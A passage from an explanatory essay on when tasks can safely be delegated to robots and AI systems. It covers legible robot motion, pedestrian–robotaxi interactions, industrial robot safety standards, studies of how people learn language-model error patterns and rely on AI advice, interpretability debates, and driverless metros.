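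For example, a robot arm might reach for the right-hand cup of a pair. Both cups are 60 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. We assume that each centimetre of detour makes a goal seem half as likely to an onlooker.

On the straight path, the hand is about 3 cm right of centre when it has moved 20 cm forward. Going to the left-hand cup from there would be a detour of just 1.6 cm, so the onlooker gives the right-hand cup a probability of about 75%. If the hand has instead swung out to 12 cm right of centre by then, that probability rises to 98%. The curved path is only 2.5 cm longer than the straight one, but somebody who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for might wonder why it didn't go straight there.

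Rearranging the table can work just as well. With the cups 30 cm to either side instead of 10 cm, the straight path gives a probability above 99% at the same stage.

To test the distinction between legible and predictable motion, Dragan and colleagues showed people videos of a moving dot, a robot and a person, each reaching in both ways. Some participants rated how well the movement matched their expectations, while others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The results supported the model's prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict.

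*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerating a robot's movements within a set limit made its intent easier to read, but exaggerating them further confused people and made them less confident that they knew the intent. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also tested people working with a physical robot, and the results suggested that clearer movement improved task performance, trust and comfort.

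A car could apply the same idea by braking earlier and a little harder than necessary. However, the model fits a pedestrian crossing less well than a table because it assumes the robot has already chosen its goal, while whether the car stops depends partly on what the pedestrian does next.

### Will pedestrians exploit cautious cars?

If cars always yield, pedestrians may stop waiting for them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does.

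A simplified version shows why the type of driver matters. Let b be the benefit to the pedestrian of not waiting, c the harm from a collision and p the probability that the car fails to yield. Crossing is worthwhile if (1 − p)·b > p·c, or equivalently p < b/(b + c). If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as waiting, the pedestrian should cross only if fewer than about one car in 100,000 would fail to yield. The next human driver may be drunk or looking at a phone, so pedestrians usually wait even when they have priority. An automated car that reliably follows the law removes most of that risk.

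In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball adds that the car must have enough visibility and room to brake. A car that needs 21 metres to stop can't yield to someone who steps out 15 metres ahead. Where cars can stop in time, he expects neighbourhoods to become friendlier to pedestrians, but he thinks slow journeys in urban traffic may discourage people from adopting autonomous cars.

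Hulse tested the prediction with real driverless shuttle pods on a shared path in Greenwich, London. Of 66 pedestrians who reached a crossing point as a pod approached, 89% didn't wait for it to pass, compared with 60% to 65% in studies of ordinary traffic. Most crossed in front of the pod, and most accepted a distance of 10 metres or less, which Hulse classed as unsafe.

These figures seem to support Millard-Ball, but the pods travelled at only 9 mph (4.2 m/s). At that speed, 10 metres gives a pedestrian 2.4 seconds, a gap some people also accept around human drivers. Hulse had no human-driven pods on the same path to compare with, so she used faster traffic from other studies. In 264 other encounters between people and pods along the path, the people mostly gave way. Hulse concluded that people weren't taking undue risks and that their initial boldness at the crossing had faded.

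Other drivers may take advantage of robotaxis. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger said human drivers cut in front because the robotaxi wouldn't compete for space. Another said that a robotaxi in Wuhan kept braking hard as other cars changed lanes or overtook. These are two passengers' impressions, so they can't show how often this happens.

Companies can make their cars less cautious. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a product manager says Waymo has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The article also quotes a pedestrian who was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front, while he was still on the crossing.

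Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, informally tested whether Waymo's cars would stop for him in San Francisco. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that over a dozen failed to do so in one week at a marked crossing. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he would take one step off the kerb and stop. Waymo replied that its software uses forward motion, among other signs, to judge whether someone intends to cross. A person who stops after one step is hard to predict, but that is a weak defence if, as Fowler argues, California law requires cars to stop for anyone on a crossing, because the car would then have to stop whatever the person intended.

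Millard-Ball's argument is sound if cars always yield, but companies can reverse that choice if yielding delays their cars too much. Pedestrians would then have a reason to wait again, because they couldn't be sure a car would stop. Cities can also use street design, which *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024) recommends for making these encounters safer.

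### Displays on the outside of cars

A car could also display what it is about to do. Researchers have tried lights, text and projections, which they call external human–machine interfaces, on automated vehicles.

Colley and colleagues put 40 people in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. When an automated car was going to yield, a band of cyan light around it pulsed slowly. With the light, participants in all three roles felt safer, trusted the cars more and found the task less demanding. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) found that pedestrians crossed earlier and more confidently when cars had displays.

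Crossing earlier helps only if it is safe to cross, which is less clear when there are several cars. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual four-lane street. Some displays gave the pedestrian advice, such as "Walk" or "Stop", while others described the car's own action, such as "Braking" or "Driving".

| Cars with displays | Average wait before crossing |
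|---|---|
| None | 11.7 seconds |
| Near lane only, describing the car | 8.9 seconds |
| Near lane only, advising the pedestrian | 7.6 seconds |
| Far lane only, either type | 9.1 to 9.5 seconds |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 seconds |

A display on the far car shortened pedestrians' wait, even though they had to cross in front of the near car first. Participants sometimes appeared to take a yielding car's signal in one lane as permission to cross the other. Advice such as "Walk" led to more of these misjudgements than messages describing the car, probably because the advice seems to apply to the whole road, while the car controls only its own stopping.

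The participants were aged 20 to 28, and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport. Children and older people might find several displays harder to interpret. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) also found that displays help some pedestrians but may distract them, and proposed showing a message only when one is needed. That seems sensible, since people already get most of the information they need from a car's movement.

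### Keeping people out, or making contact less harmful

Factories had to protect people from robots long before driverless cars appeared, and they have two main ways to do it. The older one is to put a fence around the robot. While the gate is closed, the robot can swing a heavy part at full speed without software to predict what people will do. Opening the gate stops the robot. However, the fence takes up floor space and prevents workers and robots from doing jobs together.

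People still have to enter robots' fenced areas for repairs. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths over 26 years. Most involved stationary robots, and typically the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. These figures don't give the risk per robot or per hour of work, and they leave out nonfatal injuries. They also come largely from a period when few robots worked without fences, so they can't show whether fences are safer than shared workspaces.

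The other answer lets people and robots share a space but limits the robot's speed or force. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers this too. As IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains, the 2025 revision incorporates earlier guidance on three ways of sharing a workspace:

- In hand-guided control, a worker moves the robot directly.
- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as somebody approaches.
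- Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below harmful levels.

Separation monitoring doesn't need to predict what a person intends to do, because it assumes they are walking straight towards the robot. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 metres in that time, while the arm covers 0.25. The system therefore has to trigger a stop when the person is about 0.9 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error.

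A self-driving car would be too slow to be useful if it always had to be able to stop for any pedestrian who might step off the pavement. A pedestrian 1 metre from the car's path could step into it in 0.7 seconds. With half a second of latency and firm braking, the car could stop in that time only if it were travelling at about 1.5 m/s or less, which is walking pace. At normal town speeds, the software has to predict that most people will stay on the pavement.

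Force limiting works when the moving parts are light and slow. A 10-kilogram arm moving at 0.25 m/s has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, while an 1,800-kilogram car at walking pace has nearly 1,800 joules. Clamping is a separate danger because even a slow arm can crush a hand against a table.

Whether a robot arm is safe around people also depends on its tool and its task. A force of 100 newtons spread over 20 square centimetres of padding is a firm push, but a screwdriver tip concentrates the same force on a few square millimetres. According to IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls, the revised standard therefore lets assessors approve a complete application as collaborative, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, but not a robot on its own.

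The revision also sorts robots into two classes. Class I robots have lower force and speed, and ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a new test for their maximum force. Most industrial robots belong to Class II and must meet stricter requirements. Robots can share a workspace with people, but this takes a good deal of engineering. The standard now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

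### When contact with people makes a task unsuitable

The claim that AI should stay away from jobs involving people combines three difficulties. The machine may have to predict what somebody will do, follow unwritten rules, or avoid contact that could injure someone. The extent of each difficulty varies a lot between tasks, as these judgements about typical cases suggest.

| Task | Need to predict people | Unwritten rules | Severity of contact |
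|---|---|---|---|
| Welding behind a fence | None while the gate is closed | Few | Can kill |
| Handing light parts to a worker | Useful for speed, less so for safety | Few; the worker knows the job | Low if engineers prevent clamping and sharp edges |
| Delivering parcels along a pavement | Needed to avoid getting in the way | Many | Usually low, though a robot can trip somebody |
| Driving a taxi in a city | Needed for safety | Many | Can kill |
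| Helping an old person out of bed | Needed throughout | Some, including personal preferences | High; contact is part of the job |

The first consideration in deciding whether to automate is how badly contact with the robot could hurt someone. If contact does little harm, a wrong prediction usually causes a delay of a few seconds, and the robot can learn local habits from its mistakes. The parcel robot faces much the same social problems as the taxi, but it can stop when one arises, and most people will walk around it.

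Unwritten rules are also difficult because they can contradict the written ones. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery lorry, as human drivers do, because following the rule would block the street. Developers have to decide which rules the car may break and when, even if the car slows down. Remote staff can help when a street is blocked, because the car can wait for an answer, but they can't respond fast enough when a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb.

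A robot that helps people out of bed can move slowly and doesn't have to deal with crowds of strangers. But supporting half the weight of a 70-kilogram person takes about 340 newtons, so engineers can't make the robot safe simply by keeping its force low. If the person's knees give way halfway up, letting go would cause a fall, and stopping might leave them hanging from the robot's arms.

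## Can the person who delegates predict the system's errors?

Someone who delegates a task to a machine has to decide which cases to give it and which results to check. Both decisions are easier for someone who understands the system, and a common objection to automating important work is that nobody understands how the software reaches its answers. But people mean at least three different things by understanding a system, and a person can have one kind of understanding without the others.

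### Three kinds of understanding

A person may understand how a system works, be able to predict when it will fail, or be able to check its results. An engineer can follow every step in an old thermostat, from the bending metal strip to the heater's switch. A driver can predict that the car radio will cut out in a tunnel without knowing how radio works. Anybody can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, even if nobody could read the program that produced it.

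Knight Capital's engineers could read every line of their trading program, but they didn't predict its failure or find the cause in time. Anyone can download an open language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and still not know which questions it will get wrong.

Checking is enough by itself when it takes little effort and happens before the result takes effect. Often it takes nearly as much work as doing the task, so people check only some of the results and need to predict where the errors are. Suppose an invoice sorter is 98% accurate and gets 20 out of 1,000 invoices wrong. If all 20 errors are among 50 handwritten invoices, a clerk who checks those 50 finds all the errors. If the errors are scattered at random, checking 50 invoices finds one error on average.

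A person who can neither check results nor predict errors has to rely on the system's overall record. That can be enough if failures are rare and mild, or serious but extremely rare, as with lifts. Knowing how a system works inside can help people predict and repair failures, but it isn't strictly necessary for safe delegation.

### Learning where a system fails

A system's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested what makes this boundary easy to learn. They hired online workers to play a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line. A program called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer.

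Accepting a correct recommendation from Marvin, the AI system, earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

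One worker played a version in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, and then made another mistake on a red one. It took her about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

Workers earned more when one description, such as "red squares", covered all the system's errors than when it took two, such as "red squares" and "small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

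Consistency also mattered. In the table, the "error group" is the set of objects that Marvin usually got wrong. The third column is calculated from the payments.

| Marvin's error rate in the error group | Error rate on other objects | Average gain from accepting on other objects | Did workers learn the best choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes, with practice |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes, with more difficulty |
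| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes, with more difficulty |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Hardly; about half chose well throughout |

The last row may exaggerate how hard it was to learn. A worker who always pressed the button there gave up only about a cent on each object outside the error group, so workers had little reason to experiment. But the scattered errors are also why the gain was so small. If a mistake costs four times as much as a success earns, a system with a 15% error rate outside its known error group is barely worth using.

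Each condition had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. The exclusion probably makes workers seem to learn better than an ordinary group would. Marvin's errors also depended on features that workers could see, whereas a doctor may not see what makes a diagnostic program fail.

People who know a system's weak spots can sometimes work around them as well as override the system. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which participants played a battle game with an AI that researchers had altered to stop attacking in particular situations. For example, it stopped when an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could draw the enemies out of that quarter. The paper suggests that a simpler, more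 consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable but unpredictable one.

When a developer updates a system, what users have learned about its errors can become wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats compatibility with users' expectations as a design goal for updates. Suppose an update cuts the invoice sorter's errors from 20 to 10 but moves them from handwritten invoices to printed ones. The clerk who checks only handwritten invoices caught all 20 errors before the update and misses all 10 after it.

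### What people infer from a few answers

Marvin's users had dozens of rounds with immediate feedback, but someone trying out a language model may see only a handful of answers before deciding what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from such answers.

They give an example in which a more capable model performs worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. If users of the first model notice its limits, they give it only arithmetic and get only correct answers. If users of the second assume it can do all mathematics and ask equal numbers of the three types of question, a third of its answers are wrong.

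Vafa and colleagues asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. When the questions were paired at random, most people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns regular enough for a small language model to predict.

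Vafa and colleagues used this predictor to compare people's expectations with the answers of eight models. They scored each answer as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

and scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, b is the probability people would give to its being correct, and α is how heavily wrong answers count. A given α corresponds to somebody who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means 99%.

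GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at 99% (0.379), where the much smaller Alpaca had the best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly. This reversal is weak evidence. The eight scores at 99% differ by at most 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so their order may be partly due to chance.

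The low scores of all eight models are more worrying. At the 99% threshold, a score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. A score of 0.38 means that, on average, they gave the model about a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. These figures are estimates of what people believed after seeing one answer from an unnamed model, so experienced users may predict errors better.

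People may not be especially put off when an AI fails at something easy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complicated diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

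The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more. They now suggest distinguishing between how well a system's limits match people's expectations and how clearly people can see those limits. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the errors depended on the complexity of the diagrams in both groups, so even the unexpected pattern was fairly easy to notice.

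### Wrong answers to easy questions

If language models failed only at questions people find hard, giving them the simple ones would be safe. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. They used five kinds of question:

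- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling the letters of a word
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, such as turning a patient's notes into an alphabetical list of drugs

Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on participants' estimates in a separate study of what percentage of people would fail it. The researchers tried 15 wordings of each kind of question and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (no real answer).

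Questions that people considered harder were usually harder for the models too. But in almost every case, the models also made errors on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level. The main exception was GPT-4 on science, which was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Compared with its predecessor GPT-3.5, GPT-4 improved mostly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when somebody types "Add 3913 and 92".

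The paper found that the shares of both correct and wrong answers rose as developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions. Wrong answers rose because later models gave plausible wrong answers where earlier ones had given no usable answer, which at least shows the user that something is wrong. The paper's title is easy to misread, and a researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain summarised the finding as larger models becoming less reliable on simpler questions, which leaves out the rise in correct answers.

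In another study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. Easy questions would still be safe to delegate if people caught nearly all the errors, but they did so only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams can be hard to solve but are easy to check. Unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" may take several minutes, while comparing its letters with "acknowledgements" takes a few seconds. Whether questions were safe to delegate therefore depended heavily on how easily people could check the answers. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have caught more errors in their own fields.

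On this evidence, a model makes fewer errors on simple tasks, but it still makes some. Advising people to give it simple tasks could even do harm if they stop checking answers because the questions look easy.

### Do newer models still fail this way?

The study by Zhou and colleagues is out of date in one respect, because it left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. A model that can pass a sum to a calculator shouldn't fail at adding 3913 and 92. The researchers later published dozens of examples of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they call these examples anecdotal, and the examples can't show how often such failures happen. Those models are also about two years old now.

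In more recent tests, the problem is smaller, particularly in stronger models, but it has not disappeared. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed on all ten requests in a closely related set. On instructions about the answer's word count, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on the stricter measure, while the smaller Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%.

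If errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would succeed ten times in a row only about 66% of the time, and one with 83.1% accuracy about 16% of the time. Both models did much better than that, so their errors seem to cluster around particular requests. Clustered errors give a user a pattern to learn, but the user still has to recognise the difficult requests, which may look much like the others.

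A request can also become difficult because it contains many simple instructions. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA on copying out a text while making replacements according to a list of rules. The work needs little knowledge or judgement, and a program can check every replacement. Across the seven models, performance worsened as the list grew. The variation in difficulty between requests also changed with the list's length, so a model's average on short lists doesn't reliably predict how it will do on a particular long one. Most of the models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may handle longer lists.

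Irrelevant details also cause errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. The red herring cut accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and by 21.4 points on problems that a model solved at least half the time without it. The drop was largest on problems that the models had rated easy. Except on the very hardest problems, the models' difficulty ratings had little connection with whether they got the answer right.

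AI systems may also become less reliable as an answer gets longer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports that larger models make fewer factual errors at the start of an answer but deteriorate more as it goes on. After a fabricated statement, the model's measured uncertainty soon returned to normal, but the risk of another fabrication stayed elevated for much longer. This is one researcher's work on models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so it is only a reason to test long answers separately.

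Simple questions can still be a reasonable place to start, but the tests show that a task that looks simple to a person may contain something that causes a model to make an error, such as an extra sentence or a fortieth instruction. A person who delegates such a task needs either a way to check the result or data on how well the model handles that kind of request.

### Who should decide what to delegate?

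Even when a system performs well, people may give it the wrong cases. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied classification tasks in which people worked with an AI more accurate than they were. Together they could do better than the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to pass to people, but not when people chose which cases to pass to the AI.

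As a simplified example, suppose an AI alone classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a person alone classifies 70. The AI hands the person the 20 images with its lowest confidence scores. It would have got 10 of them right, but the person gets 13, so the total rises to 83. Suppose instead that the person chooses, and keeps the 50 images that seem easiest. If how easy an image seems is unrelated to how accurately either of them classifies it, the person gets 35 right and the AI gets 40 of the other 50. The total is 75, five fewer than if the person had delegated everything.

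Fügener and colleagues attribute the poor choices to people's inability to judge their own skill. A person who doesn't know which images they will get wrong can't know which ones to hand over, however well they understand the AI. Distrust of the AI was not the reason. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a working paper on the same experiments, reports that people tried hard to follow a delegation strategy when the researchers gave them one.

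Letting the AI choose which cases to send for review works only if its confidence scores are informative. They were in these experiments, but the models in the economics exam could pick out only the hardest problems. Developers therefore need to test how well a system selects cases for review, separately from how well it does the task.

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) reports a survey, with 992 usable responses, on how much control AI should have over 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to reading bedtime stories. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation). The most common choice was 2, a person doing the task with help from AI, and no task averaged 3.5 or more. Scheduling a business meeting averaged 3.0 and serving on a jury 1.4.

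People's belief in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with their willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for tasks they would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert. The need for an explanation had no significant correlation, and neither did the harm a failure could do, once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of comparisons. If people choose in practice as they did in the survey, they rely mostly on a judgement that Vafa and colleagues found to be poor, and give too little weight to the consequences of failure.

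The survey was done before most people had used a chatbot, so its exact ratings are probably out of date. Only about five people rated each task in each version. The survey also measured preferences, so it can't show which of these tasks a machine would do safely.

### Are people and AI better together?

Many proposals for using AI safely leave the final decision to a person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

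| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| Against the better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Against the better of the two, in tasks that create content | +0.19, not significantly different from zero |
| Against the better of the two, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| Against the better of the two, where AI did better alone | −0.54 |

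People usually did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was better than they were, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) includes examples of both outcomes. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate and the combination was 69% accurate. At classifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

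Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. The comparison is also demanding, because somebody starting a new project may not know whether people or AI will do better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few to support a conclusion.

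A company might still want a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy, because that person could prevent a rare disaster or be legally responsible for the decision. But given the meta-analysis, the company can't easily assume that adding a reviewer improves safety. It would have to measure which errors the reviewer catches and which correct answers they overturn.

### When explanations help

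Vaccaro and colleagues found that giving reviewers explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average. Individual experiments suggest that this average combines helpful explanations with harmful ones.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), a later study by Bansal and other researchers, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and read it less carefully than they should.

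Explanations can reduce this over-reliance when they make checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with mazes. When a maze was hard, people accepted fewer wrong answers if an explanation traced the AI's proposed route, because they could spot an error without solving the maze themselves. The explanation made little difference when the maze was easy to solve. Similarly, a clerk using an invoice program would be able to check an amount at a glance if the program highlighted the total on the scanned page, but not if it gave a paragraph about why it chose that amount.

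People also relied less on wrong advice when the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before it showed the AI's (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants tended to like the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its interface by user ratings may pick one that encourages over-reliance.

A more direct approach is to tell people where the AI fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested short descriptions of how accurate an AI was on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could help people recognise the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. Developers have to find those groups first, and the descriptions become unreliable if an update changes where the errors occur.

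### Should important decisions require an interpretable model?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow. An explanation added to an opaque model only approximates the model and misleads people where the two differ, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace the model.

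One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a short set of rules using age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant can check those few facts, whereas a typing error among the many answers that COMPAS uses may go unnoticed. Rudin disputes the common belief that an interpretable model must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age. This is harder to argue for camera images, although she has also worked on interpretable image classifiers.

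In the same year, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the use of opaque systems in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium although its effect on mood is still only partly understood. Trials showed that both drugs worked. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can be worse evidence than a good trial. London would let doctors use an opaque system, but only for a specific task on which tests had shown it to be accurate.

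In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals had treated these patients more intensively. Using the model to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would have counted the mistake as accurate, but a doctor who could read the model could see that something was wrong.

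This supports Rudin wherever a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one. London's standard still holds only if the trial measures what happens when people act on the system's output. Such a trial would eventually reveal the asthma problem, but some patients might be harmed first. Inspecting the model before the trial would be cheaper and safer.

For tasks such as recognising pedestrians, however, nobody has a readable model that performs comparably. Developers then have to either meet London's standard, which includes using the system only in conditions they have tested, or leave the task to people.

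### Reactions too fast to explain

A driving system or robot controller may have to respond within 50 milliseconds, which is too little time for anyone to read an explanation or approve the action. Reading a ten-word explanation takes about 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. An explanation after the event can help engineers repair the system, as the records of the Tempe crash did, but it can't prevent the error it explains. The person who delegates the task therefore has to know beforehand what the machine could do and how often it is likely to go wrong.

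If a system has fixed limits, the person who delegates can partly predict its errors without knowing anything about the controller. If a robot arm can't exceed 0.25 metres per second and always stops within 0.4 seconds of a fault, it travels at most 10 centimetres after the fault begins. This holds whatever the controller outputs, as long as a separate mechanism enforces the limits.

Developers also need tests, because a machine can stay within its limits and still choose badly. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because the probability of seeing no failures at a failure rate of p is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Showing that emergency braking fails less than once in a million attempts therefore takes about 3 million successful trials in a row.

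The trials have to resemble the real task. Ten thousand frames from one drive on a sunny afternoon are not ten thousand independent tests. The learned controller also has to run the machine during the trials. Simchowitz and colleagues found that a controller trained by imitation could get better at prediction when tested on recordings while getting worse at control. Even a long record of trials may not apply once conditions change. For example, moving the camera made the robot model π0 fail at most of its tasks.

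Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that a short test works for licensing people because human drivers resemble one another. From an hour on the road and a written exam, an examiner can infer a good deal about how somebody will drive elsewhere. A learned system might pass the same test and still make a mistake that no human driver would. Gavran makes a similar argument about software, where a few tests may be enough for a human programmer's code but AI-written code needs many more, or a formal model to test it against.

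The comparison is slightly too favourable to human drivers, since a licence test can't show who will later drive drunk or fall asleep. Examiners can also draw on a century of experience with earlier drivers. Developers can build a comparable record for a learned system, perhaps faster, because every car in a fleet can run the same software. But when they change that software or send the cars somewhere new, they have to work out how much of the old record still applies.

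## Making a control task simpler and guarding the controller

When developers can't make a controller reliable enough for its environment, they can sometimes make the task easier by keeping people out of the area or giving every vehicle a fixed path. They can also put a simpler mechanism between the controller and the motors to block commands that would lead to an accident.

### Driverless metros

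Cities have automated metros far more readily than cars, even though a metro train can't steer around people and needs about 250 metres to stop from 80 km/h if it brakes at 1 m/s². By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one metro line that could run without staff on the train, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from UITP, the international public transport association. The total length of these lines had grown by 75% in three years to 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro network.

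Rolling Stock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* gives only 1,686 km for 2023, citing a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger. The two counts presumably include different lines. Riyadh has since opened a 176 km driverless network, which Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* lists as the longest in the world.

Metros have their own tracks, with no level crossings or other traffic. The remaining hazard is people falling or climbing onto the track, which is the highest risk to passengers' safety according to Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*. Most driverless lines keep people off the track with a glass wall along the platform, with doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. According to an older figure in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, 85% of stations on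 automated lines had these doors.

Platform screen doors protect people whether or not the train has a driver. A 2016 study of Seoul's subway estimated that they reduced suicides at stations by 89%, so a driverless line's good safety record may be due more to its doors than to its software. Tunnels also keep out the weather, but UITP (2020) found that automated lines had almost as many elevated stations as underground ones.

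With all this removed, the controller mainly has to track each train's position, keep the trains apart and stop them in line with the doors. Engineers can write rules for that, but the rules can still fail, and an orderly environment doesn't protect passengers from faults in the train itself. In June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit a buffer, injuring 14 people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and nothing checked which way the motors would turn.

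### Warehouse robots and mine trucks

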